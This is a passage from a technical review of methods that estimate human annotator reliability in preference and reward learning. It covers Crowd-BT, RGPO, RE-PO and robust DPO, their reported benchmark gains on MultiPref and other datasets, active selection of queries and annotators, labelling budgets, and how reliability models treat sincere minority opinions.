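Crowd-BT gives each of these labels a credibility of 0.35, which is low but above the 0.12 probability that the model gave A beforehand. Each label therefore pushes the reward gap towards A with a weight of 0.23, the difference between the two, and the model's mistake shrinks. Crowd-BT also lowers its estimates of the annotators' reliability, but it can't lower them far without contradicting their labels on other queries.

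In Deep Crowd-BT, that restraint is weaker. The reliability network can use the conflict between the co-labels and the reward to lower α for this query without changing it for the annotators' other labels. Lowering α from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces the loss, because it raises the probability the model gives each observed label from 0.27 to 0.80. Each label for A then widens B's lead, with a weight of 0.10. Reversing the reward gap and replacing α with 1 − α leaves the probability of any label unchanged. In Crowd-BT, this symmetry holds only for the whole crowd at once, but a flexible reliability network can come close to having it for each query separately.

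The initial phase offers some protection. With α at 0.99, each of the three labels would push towards A with a weight of 0.81, so the reward network may correct the mistake before the reliability network learns to treat those labels as unreliable. The limit on large rewards also helps. Neither guarantees a correction, and Zhang and Kashima don't test what happens when training starts from a bad reward. Hosseini and colleagues' tests of TriTrust-PBRL showed that a bad start can lock in a reversed reward, but their experts shared no queries, so there were no other labels on the same query that could have corrected it.

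The method of Raykar and colleagues is less vulnerable to this circularity because the reward counts as only one vote alongside the labels. In the same example, the log odds for A are −2 + 3 × 1.39 = 2.16, so A is better with probability 0.90 even though the reward favors B. But the weight of the reward's vote has no upper limit. If the network gave B a lead of 6, the probability that A is better would be only 0.14, and the method would treat all three labels as probably wrong. It would then lower the annotators' estimated accuracies, which would reduce the weight of their labels on other queries.

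Developers can check each label against a model that was not trained on it. Cleanlab's *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators*, a software tutorial, takes this approach with classification data. The user trains a classifier on majority votes and obtains out-of-sample predictions, which the software uses to improve the consensus and score the annotators. For preferences, a developer could split the queries into groups and check the labels in each group with a reward network trained on the other groups. This prevents a network from confirming a label it has memorised, but if the other groups contain the same mistake, the network's prediction will repeat it.

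Co-labels can be misleading when annotators share mistakes, just as they can make a weighted vote wrong if it assumes independent errors. Deep Crowd-BT takes the annotators' embeddings as input, so it could in principle learn that agreement among some annotators is weak evidence. But it would have to learn this from labels that contain the shared mistakes, and the Atari experiments didn't test whether it can, because their annotators all erred independently.

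Co-labels also require annotators to label the same queries. If no two annotators do, the three averages are always zero, and Deep Crowd-BT can estimate reliability only from the annotator's identity and a reward prediction that may be wrong. On Seaquest, removing the co-labels made almost no difference, which suggests that this version can still work. But that test removed them only from the reliability network's input. The reward network still trained on several labels per query, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when each query is labelled by only one annotator.

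The papers introducing the two later methods closest to Deep Crowd-BT do not test it independently. Hosseini and colleagues describe the model and explain how theirs differs, but leave it out of their experiments. Chhan and colleagues don't run it either, and object that learning only from recordings may limit the reward to the kinds of behaviour recorded.

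## Does estimating annotator reliability help with language-model preference data?

Most evidence for reliability models comes from documents, faces and simulated robots. Two recent methods apply the same ideas to language models, with higher reported benchmark scores. There is only weak evidence that these gains come from distinguishing reliable annotators from unreliable ones, partly because few public datasets record who gave each label.

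### Which datasets identify their annotators

MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies, has the annotator identifiers needed to model reliability and the multiple labels per comparison needed for pooling. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, report that it contains 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, for a total of 41,844 labels. The labels come from 227 annotators, some of them experts in the subject.

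Annotators gave an average of 184 labels each. For someone with a reliability of 0.8, 184 labels give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.03 if the right answers are known, or about 0.07 if the learner has to judge the labels against rewards that are about 1 apart. Either estimate is precise enough to be useful, but many annotators labelled far fewer than the average.

HelpSteer2, another public dataset, has several people's scores for each reply but doesn't identify the annotators. Huang and colleagues therefore treated each of six positions in the list of annotations as one person, so everyone who appears first in a list counts as annotator 0. Each position has plenty of labels, but each reliability estimate describes a position that many people may have filled.

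They defend this stand-in by pointing out that the positions differ. Estimated reliability ranges from 0.479 to 0.699, scores are higher on average in the first three positions, and score differences between replies are smallest in the last. If people filled the positions at random, all six would look alike, so position carries some information. But the differences between positions may not come from differences between people. For example, if the dataset's creators asked for extra annotations only when the first few disagreed, the later positions would look unreliable because their queries were harder.

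Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiments in *RE-PO* on two datasets that have no annotator information at all. Both were built from the prompts of UltraFeedback, a collection of model-written replies. One is named after ArmoRM, a reward model, which suggests that software rather than people chose the preferred replies.

Without annotator identifiers, Crowd-BT, gap scaling and Dawid-Skene can estimate only one reliability for the whole crowd. Huang and colleagues say that very few public datasets have several labels per comparison, and they tested only MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Of the datasets in these two studies, only MultiPref allows a proper test of individual annotators' reliability.

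### RGPO, from votes to a weighted loss

Both methods work with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Liu and colleagues explain that DPO trains the language model on the comparisons in one stage, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but defines a reply's reward as a constant times log(π / π₀), where π is the reply's probability under the model being trained and π₀ is its probability under the original model.

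Huang and colleagues call their method Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, or RGPO. It first pools the votes on each query with the Dawid-Skene method and then trains on the pooled answers:

1. Code each annotator's judgment as a vote for A, a vote for B or a tie. If annotators scored the replies separately, the difference between their two scores determines the vote.
2. Run Dawid-Skene EM with three possible right answers: A is better, B is better, or the two are equally good. Each annotator has a 3 × 3 confusion matrix, which can describe someone who often calls a tie when one reply is better.
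3. Take the most probable answer for each query, and drop the query if that answer is a tie.
4. Give each annotator a reliability score q, the average of the three diagonal entries of their matrix. This is their chance of being right, averaged over the three possible answers.
5. Set aside the tie votes on each query and compute P, the share of the remaining annotators' total q that belongs to those who voted for A.
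6. Compute the query's consistency, s = 1 − H, where H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the entropy of the split. Consistency is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.
7. Multiply the query's DPO loss by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ is a setting that is 1 by default.

When five annotators are equally reliable, q cancels and P is the share of votes. A 5–0 vote has P = 1, so H is 0 and s is 1. A 3–2 vote has P = 0.6, so H is 0.971 and s is 0.029.

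| Vote | Consistency, s | Weight on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1 | 0.881 |
| 3–2 | 0.029 | 0.515 |

Before the last step, the unanimous query counts about 34 times as much as the contested one. The last step reduces that ratio to 1.7 to 1, because the tanh formula never gives a weight below 0.5. MultiPref has four labels per query, and a 3–1 vote there gets a weight of 0.593.

Differences in reliability change these weights only slightly. If the three annotators in the majority have a q of 0.8 and the two dissenters have a q of 0.5, the weight of the 3–2 query rises from 0.515 to 0.563. One reason is that q is a poor voting weight. With three possible answers, a spammer who ignores the replies still has a q of 1/3, and so counts for over 40% as much as an annotator with a q of 0.8. The optimal log-odds weights would give the spammer a weight of zero. The EM step does weigh votes properly,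 so most of the effect of reliability must come from the pooled answers.

The pooled answer also remains a hard label after weighting. When annotators split 3–2 on a query, RGPO pushes the winner's reward up less strongly, but there is no point at which it stops.

### What RGPO gained

Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, by adjusting small added matrices instead of all the parameters. Their baselines were DPO and two variants of it, SimPO and IPO, trained on labels from an unweighted vote. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a version of GPT-4 on 805 prompts. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long replies. Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts and compares the model's replies with those of another version of GPT-4.

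With DPO, the length-controlled win rates were:

| Data and model | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama | 30.28% | 35.55% | 38.30% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | 49.12% | 50.82% | 51.95% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 30.28% | 28.78% | 31.82% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | 49.12% | 44.34% | 46.42% |

RGPO raised this measure in all 12 combinations of dataset, model and training method, by 0.06 to 11.7 percentage points. On Arena-Hard, it raised the win rate in 10 of the 12 and lowered it slightly in the other two, both with Qwen on MultiPref.

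RGPO's largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model worse. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone cut Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO added, the win rate was 26.1%, much higher than with SimPO alone but still lower than before training. Qwen with DPO on HelpSteer2 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. When training on a dataset makes a model worse, any change that weakens the training will look like an improvement, so these results are weak evidence that RGPO identified the right annotators.

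### Better labels or fewer contested queries?

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of RGPO one at a time, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on unweighted votes | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Full RGPO | 38.30% | 46.60% |
| Consistency weights without the EM step | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| EM step without consistency weights | 37.48% | 45.40% |
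| DPO after removing low-confidence labels | 36.08% | 45.20% |

The EM step alone produced 70% of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and nearly 60% of the gain on Arena-Hard. Down-weighting contested queries had almost no effect by itself.

But the EM step also removes more queries from training. Both versions left out ties, and the EM step labeled 29.03% of MultiPref queries as ties, compared with 12.27% for the unweighted vote. RGPO therefore trained on 7,424 queries instead of 9,177, or 19% fewer. This also explains why RGPO took 19% less time per pass through the data, which Huang and colleagues present as a gain in training efficiency. The improvement could come from correcting the answers on the remaining queries, or from dropping 1,753 queries on which the two replies were about equally good.

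A fair test would use unweighted votes to drop the same number of contested queries, so that annotator reliability played no part. The closest comparison is the confidence filter in the last row of the table, but it removed only the 4% of labels that annotators had marked "not-confident" or "random-guess". It still achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard and a fifth of the gain on AlpacaEval 2.

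Filtering can help without any information about annotators. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models that check each other's choice of training data. In its experiments, a language model did worse with a reward model trained on a full, noisy dataset than with one trained only on the high-quality comparisons.

Some of RGPO's gain may also be chance. Huang and colleagues varied λ, which controls how much the weights differ between unanimous and contested queries. The weights run from 0.5 to 0.69 at λ = 2.5 and from 0.5 to 0.66 at λ = 3. Such similar weights should produce nearly the same model, but the length-controlled win rates were 36.40% and 39.08%, a difference about as large as RGPO's whole gain over DPO in the table. The study lists a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown, and a gain of two or three points in any one row could be partly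 luck. The consistent direction of the gains across 12 combinations is better evidence that RGPO has some benefit.

The weights can also hurt performance. Using the consistency s directly as the weight, without the tanh formula, gave a win rate of 35.54%, no better than plain DPO and almost two points below the EM step without weights. If this isn't chance, contested queries contain information that a model loses when they get almost no weight.

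### RE-PO and the credibility of each label

RE-PO (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization) uses Crowd-BT's label-flip likelihood without pooling labels first, but replaces the table of scores with DPO's reward. Cao and colleagues fit it by EM, training the language model with each label's credibility as a soft label. With DPO, a label then has the same weight as it does in Crowd-BT.

Cao and colleagues start every annotator at an η of 0.9. Recomputing every η from the full dataset after each step would be slow, so RE-PO updates it from small batches. The new η is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the average credibility of that annotator's labels in the batch. After an annotator has appeared in five batches, the starting value still has a weight of 59% in their η. This pulls the estimates for annotators with few labels toward 0.9, much as a prior would. The drawback is that the estimate always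 fluctuates about as much as an average over 19 batches, however many labels the annotator gives.

To test the estimates, Cao and colleagues took GPT-4o's preferences as the truth, randomly flipped a different share of the labels in each copy of a dataset, and treated each copy as an annotator. The estimated reliabilities closely matched the true ones. But the model assumes this kind of random error, so the test shows that the fitting works, not that real annotators behave this way.

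The two UltraFeedback-based datasets have no annotator identifiers, so RE-PO used one shared η for all labels. It still raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.3 to 7.0 points in all eight combinations of two models (Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) and four training methods. These gains can't come from distinguishing between annotators, so they must come from comparing each label with the model's own rewards, or from training less hard on labels that may be wrong.

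In one example of what this judging can catch, a prompt asked for a single number classifying a text. Both replies gave the right number, but the one marked as better went on to invent and answer a series of unrelated questions, while the one marked as worse added a short explanation. RE-PO gave this label a credibility of 0.037.

The 7-point gain for DPO with Mistral probably overstates the method's benefit. Cao and colleagues got it by starting η at 0.9 and updating it by 10% per batch, while the seven other settings they tried gave gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points. They used the best setting for their main experiments and measured it on the same benchmark.

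On MultiPref, RE-PO estimated a separate reliability, η, for each of the 227 annotators. Its length-controlled win rate was 31.8% for Mistral and 41.1% for Llama, compared with 28.8% and 36.7% for plain DPO. On the other datasets, where all annotators shared one η, the gains over DPO were 7.0 points for Mistral and 3.3 for Llama. The gain with separate reliabilities was therefore smaller for Mistral and slightly larger for Llama, which doesn't show that they help, and the comparison is rough because the datasets differ. Running RE-PO on MultiPref with one shared η would have settled the question, but Cao and colleagues compared RE-PO only with plain DPO.

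RE-PO and RGPO also give very different reliability estimates for the same 227 annotators. Most of RE-PO's estimates are close to 1, while RGPO's average is 0.646. The scales differ because RGPO counts a vote for A as wrong when the pooled answer is a tie, and RE-PO's η measures only errors beyond those the Bradley-Terry model already predicts. Neither number is the share of labels an annotator gets right.

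### Losses that assume one noise rate

An older approach, robust DPO, needs neither identifiers nor several labels per query. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced it in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). It assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, and the developer has to supply ε. If L is the DPO loss for the label as given and L′ the loss for the reversed label, robust DPO minimises

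[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on the correct labels, so it removes the shrinkage of reward gaps that flipped labels cause. It makes no attempt to find out which labels are wrong. Label smoothing, a simpler alternative, replaces each label with a soft label of 1 − ε. For an error rate of 20%, these are the weights with which one label pushes the reward gap towards the reply it favours:

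| Loss | Label contradicts a gap of 4 | Label agrees with a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Label smoothing | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Robust DPO | 1.32 | 0.35 |
| RE-PO with η = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Robust DPO gives the suspicious label even more influence than plain DPO does, and relies on the correct labels' added influence to outweigh it. Label smoothing reduces the gap when it grows too large, so its weight is negative in the last column. RE-PO is the only method that gives the suspicious label almost no influence.

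Cao and colleagues compared all four on the UltraFeedback-based data, where RE-PO also used a single reliability. The length-controlled win rates were:

| Method | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Robust DPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

Robust DPO did no better than plain DPO. RE-PO clearly did best overall, but label smoothing beat it in two of the eight combinations: SimPO with Llama, and CPO (another variant of DPO) with Mistral. This suggests that judging labels individually is usually better than applying the same correction to all of them, even when the annotators' identities are unknown.

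Other researchers have also moved away from a single noise rate. Pan and colleagues argue that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement, so error rates should vary between prompts. Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, adapt DPO to preference labels that flip with a probability that depends on the comparison. *Reliability-Aware Preference Learning for LLM Reward Models* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2025) presents RAPL. According to Hosseini and colleagues, RAPL estimates the reliability of each judgment and weights the training of the reward model accordingly. Unlike RGPO and RE-PO, it trains an explicit reward model.

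### Model judges and partial replication

All the benchmark results for RGPO and RE-PO come from language models acting as judges. A higher win rate means that the judge preferred the trained model's replies more often, but the human annotators might not have agreed. This matters particularly for reliability methods, because a method that gives more weight to annotators who agree with language models will score well even if the other annotators were just as careful. Cao and colleagues repeated their MultiPref evaluation with a different judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and RE-PO still beat plain DPO. The result is therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one judge, but the two language models may have similar preferences.

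Comparing the trained model's preferences with new human labels would be a more direct test. MultiPref also makes it easy to check the reliability estimates, since experts should on average score higher than other annotators on questions in their own field.

The two studies partly replicate each other, since separate teams found that some treatment of unreliable labels helps on MultiPref. Both trained Llama 3 8B on this dataset and used AlpacaEval 2. Their results for plain DPO were close, at 35.55% for Huang and colleagues and 36.7% for Cao and colleagues, and their reliability methods did better by 2.75 and 4.4 points respectively. But neither team ran the other's method, and Hosseini and colleagues, who describe both, tested neither. The two teams also didn't compare their methods on MultiPref with versions that have the annotator identifiers removed or shuffled, which would show how much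 of the gain depends on knowing who gave each label.

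## Should a labelling budget buy more pairs, more labels per pair or better annotators?

MultiPref has four labels for each query, while most preference datasets have one. The same 41,844 labels could have covered four times as many queries, or the same money could have bought fewer labels from better annotators. Repeated labels help identify reliable annotators, but new queries provide more information about the reward. For ranking a fixed list of items, the evidence favours labelling many pairs once each. The case for doing so is weaker for chatbot replies, because most appear in only one comparison.

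### Many pairs once, or a few pairs many times

When a pair has a clear right answer, a label from an annotator with a reliability of 0.8 provides 0.28 bits of information about it, where 1 bit would settle the question. Five such labels provide 1.39 bits if they are on five unrelated pairs, but only 0.76 bits if they are all on the same pair, because the later labels mostly repeat the earlier ones.

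Chen and colleagues spent 4,000 simulated labels in three different ways, with 100 items and 100 annotators whose reliability averaged 0.667. At λ = 0.1, the results were:

| Arrangement | Plain Bradley-Terry accuracy | Crowd-BT accuracy | Correlation of estimated and true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, 1 label each | 0.849 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| 400 pairs, 10 labels each | 0.803 | 0.893 | 0.957 |
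| 200 pairs, 20 labels each | 0.745 | 0.793 | 0.972 |

Both methods did best with one label per pair. Crowd-BT's lead over plain Bradley-Terry was also largest there, at 10.6 percentage points, so it didn't need repeated labels to tell the annotators apart. Each annotator gave about 40 labels in every arrangement. Even a developer who knew all the right answers could expect a correlation of only about 0.96 from 40 labels per person, so repeated labels had almost nothing to add. (The 0.972 is slightly above that limit, presumably by chance.)

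Crowd-BT could estimate an annotator's reliability this well because each item appeared in about 80 comparisons, nearly all made by other annotators. The item scores were therefore a good standard for judging that annotator's labels.

The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of new pairs. Its annotators are as accurate on close pairs as on clear ones, so ten labels on one pair show which item is better but not by how much. With real annotators, a 6–4 split suggests a smaller gap than a 10–0 split, which makes repeated labels more useful.

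This indirect check needs annotators to judge some of the same items or, for a neural network, similar ones. If each item has its own score and appears in only one comparison, the fitted scores agree with every label, right or wrong. The check also fails if two groups of annotators judge separate sets of items, because the scores can't show whether everyone in one group misread the instructions and reversed their labels. In both cases it is worth paying for some overlap, which the pooling methods described earlier also require.

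### Choosing the next query and the next annotator

Instead of fixing the arrangement in advance, a developer can choose each label in light of the previous ones. Chen and colleagues do this with the fast version of Crowd-BT, which stores each score and each reliability as a distribution:

1. For every combination of a pair and an annotator, compute how each of the two possible answers would change these distributions.
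2. Measure each change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is larger the further the new distribution is from the old one. Add up the changes for the two scores, plus γ times the change for the annotator's reliability.
3. Average the totals for the two answers, weighting each by its predicted probability.
4. Buy the label with the highest average, update the distributions and start again.

With 100 items and 100 annotators, there are 495,000 combinations to consider for each label, though a developer can evaluate them in parallel.

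The weight γ sets how much information about the annotator counts in the rule. At γ = 0 it doesn't count at all, and at γ = 1 the sum is the ordinary expected information gain. Suppose an untested annotator starts at Beta(10, 1) and there are two possible queries. One compares two items with equal mean scores and a variance of 1. The other compares two items whose scores are known to differ by 4.

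| Query | Information about the scores | Information about the annotator | Total at γ = 1 | Total at γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain pair | 0.183 | 0 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| Known pair | 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.316 |

The known pair works as a test of the annotator, and the rule prefers it only when γ is above about 5.8.

Chen and colleagues simulated a crowd with an average reliability of 0.667 and started the algorithm with the assumption that every annotator was good. At γ = 0, accuracy rose steeply, then fell as labels accumulated, because many queries went to bad annotators. At γ = 30, accuracy rose slowly at first, because the first few hundred labels were mostly used to test annotators. At γ = 5, the method clearly beat random selection.

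How much testing pays depends on the crowd. These are accuracies averaged over the whole course of labelling:

| Average reliability | γ = 0 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.841 | 0.837 | 0.834 |
| 0.750 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.812 |
| 0.667 | 0.734 | 0.770 | 0.784 |

Unnecessary testing lost less than a percentage point in the good crowd, while too little testing lost five points in the worst of the three crowds. Chen and colleagues recommend a γ of 5 when the budget is tight and 10 when it is ample. Another option is to start with a high γ and halve it after each quarter of the budget.

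### The claim of 90% of the accuracy for 3% of the cost

On the reading-difficulty data, Chen and colleagues report that active selection reached 90% of the best accuracy with about 3% of the labels. The best accuracy was 0.684, so 90% of it is 0.616. A random ranking would score 0.5, so active selection with 3% of the labels achieved only about 63% of the possible improvement over chance.

Random selection also needed far fewer than all 12,728 labels to reach the same targets:

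| Share of the best accuracy | γ = 0 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 850 | 2,150 |
| 95% | 700 | 850 | 2,450 | 5,350 |
| 98% | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 | 7,250 |

Choosing labels well therefore reduced the labelling needed by a factor of about five, mostly by selecting informative pairs. The 3% figure comes from γ = 0, which gives no weight to learning about annotators, and γ = 5 was ahead only at the highest target. This is consistent with the crowd already being fairly reliable.

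With active selection, annotators also no longer receive a random mix of pairs. If the rule sends close pairs to trusted annotators and clear ones to untested annotators, it can distort the reliability estimates it depends on, because Crowd-BT can underestimate the reliability of annotators who receive harder pairs.

### Aiming for a better ranking

Chen, Jiao and Lin criticise the information-gain rule as a heuristic without a well-defined objective. They instead buy the label with the largest expected improvement in the ranking's accuracy, measured by Kendall's tau. Ideally, they would plan all the remaining labels together, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the budget, so their method looks only one label ahead. It also approximates the beliefs about the scores with a Dirichlet distribution, under which sorting the items gives the best ranking.

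Chen, Jiao and Lin report high accuracy at a lower labelling cost on simulated and real data. But their rule is based on only the next label, so the expected improvement is zero, apart from approximation errors, if neither answer would change the ranking. A label that only tests an annotator therefore has no value under this rule, much as in Crowd-BT at γ = 0, although each label still updates the reliability estimate of whoever gave it.

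Updating after every label is also impractical when hundreds of people work at once. Chen, Jiao and Lin suggest sending out the highest-scoring pairs in batches so that annotators wait less.

Uncertainty can guide the choice of queries in reinforcement learning too. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) had four simulated trainers mark an agent's actions as right or wrong, rather than compare pairs. The agent also received an ordinary reward from its environment. After each episode, the method requested feedback on the actions it was least sure were optimal. The trainers were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the method estimated their reliability as it went.

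In a simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, they measured how much of the training period virtual patients spent in the healthy blood-glucose range:

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Feedback on random actions accounted for most of the improvement, and choosing which actions to get feedback on added 5 to 8 points. In small grid games, this choice made almost no difference when many routes led to success, but it mattered more when the agent had to pass through particular squares. A developer can therefore expect careful selection to help more when a few decisions determine the outcome.

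### What a better annotator is worth

The (2η − 1)² formula given earlier for close queries makes one label from an annotator with reliability 0.95 worth 2.25 labels from someone at 0.8, and about 20 from someone at 0.6. An expert at 0.95 is therefore slightly better value than a worker at 0.8 if the expert charges twice as much per label, but worse value at three times the price.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses the gap-scaling model and finds that the less reliable annotator can be more informative, even at the same price. An annotator with β = 1 picks the better item 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 88% at a gap of 2, while one with β = 10 picks it almost every time in both cases. If the learner already knows which item is better, only the first annotator's answers help it estimate how much better it is.

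One method chooses the annotator whose next answer should most reduce the expected error in the learned reward. It was tested on a simulated restaurant recommender with three features and 21 annotators, whose reliability, β, ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 queries, it learned the reward more accurately than always asking the most reliable annotator. It first asked annotators with high β, to learn which restaurants were better, and then those with lower β, to learn how much better they were.

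This advantage depends on the kind of mistake annotators make. In the label-flip model, a less reliable annotator's label is equivalent to a more reliable annotator's label with extra random flips, so it can never contain more information. The result also requires the learner to know each β in advance. Otherwise, frequent mistakes could come from either a small gap or a poor annotator. A developer who only needs the right order also has little need to know how large the gaps are.

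*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds a price for each comparison and the option of not asking anyone. At each step, the algorithm either acts on its current estimate of the reward or pays for a comparison from a chosen annotator. It plans several steps ahead, so it asks only when the answer is likely to improve later actions enough to cover the cost.

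In simulations of a system that recommends conferences to a student, this algorithm earned more reward than algorithms that queried annotators for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did much better when it could choose the annotator than when it received a random one. Both comparisons exaggerate its advantage, though, because two of the three annotators were nearly useless, with β values of 0 and 0.01, while the third had a β of 50. The fixed-period algorithms estimated rewards from the annotator with a β of 0.01, who would pick the better of two items only 52% of the time when their rewards differed by 7.

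Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β when it isn't known. If several annotators repeatedly judge the same pair, the log odds of each person's choices are proportional to their β. In a simulation with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, a quarter of the better annotator's β, although they call the estimates accurate. People remember their previous answers, so a test with human annotators would need different pairs with similar reward gaps.

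### What gold pairs cost

Gold pairs measure reliability more directly, but someone has to establish the right answers, and each gold pair an annotator labels uses up a label that adds nothing to the reward model. Establishing the answers can take little work, because all annotators can label the same gold pairs. The share of labels used up depends on how much each person labels. Five gold pairs per person would have taken a quarter of the average annotator's 20 labels in the reading study, but less than 3% of the average of 184 in MultiPref.

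A short test on gold pairs doesn't filter annotators well. If annotators must get four out of five right, 19% of spammers pass and 26% of annotators with a reliability of 0.8 fail. If they must get eight out of ten right, 5% of spammers pass, but 32% of those with a reliability of 0.8 fail. The results are better used as a starting estimate of each annotator's reliability in Crowd-BT, because later labels can correct it.

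Gold pairs used this way can partly replace testing annotators during active selection. In the simulated crowd with an average reliability of 0.667, five gold pairs per person raised Crowd-BT's average accuracy at γ = 5 from 0.770 to 0.809. With those gold pairs, raising γ to 20 lowered accuracy to 0.774, because further testing was mostly redundant. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they counted the gold labels against the budget. There would have been 500 gold labels for 100 annotators.

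Choosing gold pairs by annotator agreement avoids the need for an expert but takes many labels. The rule of more than ten annotators and at least 90% agreement requires at least 11 labels per query. If every annotator has a reliability of 0.8, even a query with an obvious answer qualifies only 32% of the time with 11 labels, so each gold pair takes about 34 labels. Those labels also train the reward model, but agreement can't be used to detect when most annotators are wrong.

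### Dividing a budget

When each pair of chatbot replies gets only one label, it is hard to check how reliable the annotators are. One compromise is to have every annotator label the same small set of pairs and to use the remaining labels on new pairs. Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 labels. If 50 annotators give 200 labels each, 20 shared pairs take 1,000 labels and leave 9,000 for new pairs. If 500 annotators give 20 labels each, the same 20 shared pairs take the whole budget. The number of annotators therefore matters as much as the number of labels per pair.

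If the group's pooled answers are correct, 20 shared queries are enough to find spammers and adversarial annotators, but not to rank the good ones. The developer can then assign later queries at random among the annotators who did well.

Relying on fewer people gives each person's habits and opinions more influence. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated reliability may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so a system that favours annotators it rates as reliable could stop asking some groups. They suggest checking the estimates for such bias and limiting how unevenly the system allocates queries.

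## When is a dissenting annotator mistaken, and when merely of another opinion?

An annotator whose background differs from most of the crowd's can get a low reliability estimate without making any mistakes. Every reliability model so far assumes that one shared reward exists and treats departures from it as errors. Chen and colleagues define an annotator's reliability as the probability of agreeing with the true preference, which assumes that each query has one. Gap scaling assumes everyone perceives the same rewards, with more or less noise.

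According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), developers using reinforcement learning from human feedback also treat conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. This assumption remains standard in work on crowds. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares Crowd-BT, gap scaling and several other methods, each of which outputs a single list of consensus scores.

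A reliability estimate measures agreement with the fitted consensus. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models understand emotion, explicitly warns that its annotator reliabilities are model estimates and not independent measurements of accuracy.

### Sixty people against forty

Suppose 100 people each answer the same query once. Sixty sincerely prefer reply A and 40 sincerely prefer reply B. Plain Bradley-Terry fits a reward gap of log(60/40), or 0.405, and so predicts that 60% of people prefer A, which accurately describes the crowd.

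Crowd-BT with every η starting at 1 fits the same gap in its first round, then updates the reliabilities. For someone who chose B, the label has probability 0.4η + 0.6(1 − η), which is highest at η = 0. All 40 dissenters therefore get a reliability of 0, and the other 60 keep a reliability of 1. In the next round, Crowd-BT inverts the 40 labels and counts 100 votes for A. No label now opposes a larger gap, so only the pull towards the virtual item limits it:

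| Strength of the pull, λ | Fitted gap | Predicted share who prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 99.2% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 94% |

The labels would fit equally well if the 40 annotators were reliable and the 60 were adversarial. Gap scaling has the same problem, since it can give the 40 negative trust. Forbidding reversals by keeping η at or above 0.5 hardly helps, because Crowd-BT then ignores the 40 labels, and the 60 unopposed votes still produce a gap of 4.3 at λ = 1.

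A single label is very weak evidence that someone is adversarial, so a prior on reliability helps. *E³mo-Bench* uses a Beta(10, 2) prior, which peaks at 0.9. With that prior added to Crowd-BT, the 40 dissenters would keep a reliability of about 0.89 and the gap would settle near 0.55.

The protection fails if the same 40 people take the minority side on 20 such queries. Their estimated reliability then falls to about 0.73 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, when the model starts to invert their labels. Occasional dissent is much safer, because at a gap of 0.405 Crowd-BT gives an annotator a reliability of 1 as long as they contradict no more than 40% of the fitted preferences. Annotators who dissent consistently are most at risk, and they are also the most likely to hold a different opinion.

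### The voting rule inside Bradley-Terry

Plain Bradley-Terry combines opposing preferences into one ranking without inverting anyone's labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the model ranks items by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An item's Borda count is the average probability that a random annotator prefers it to another item.

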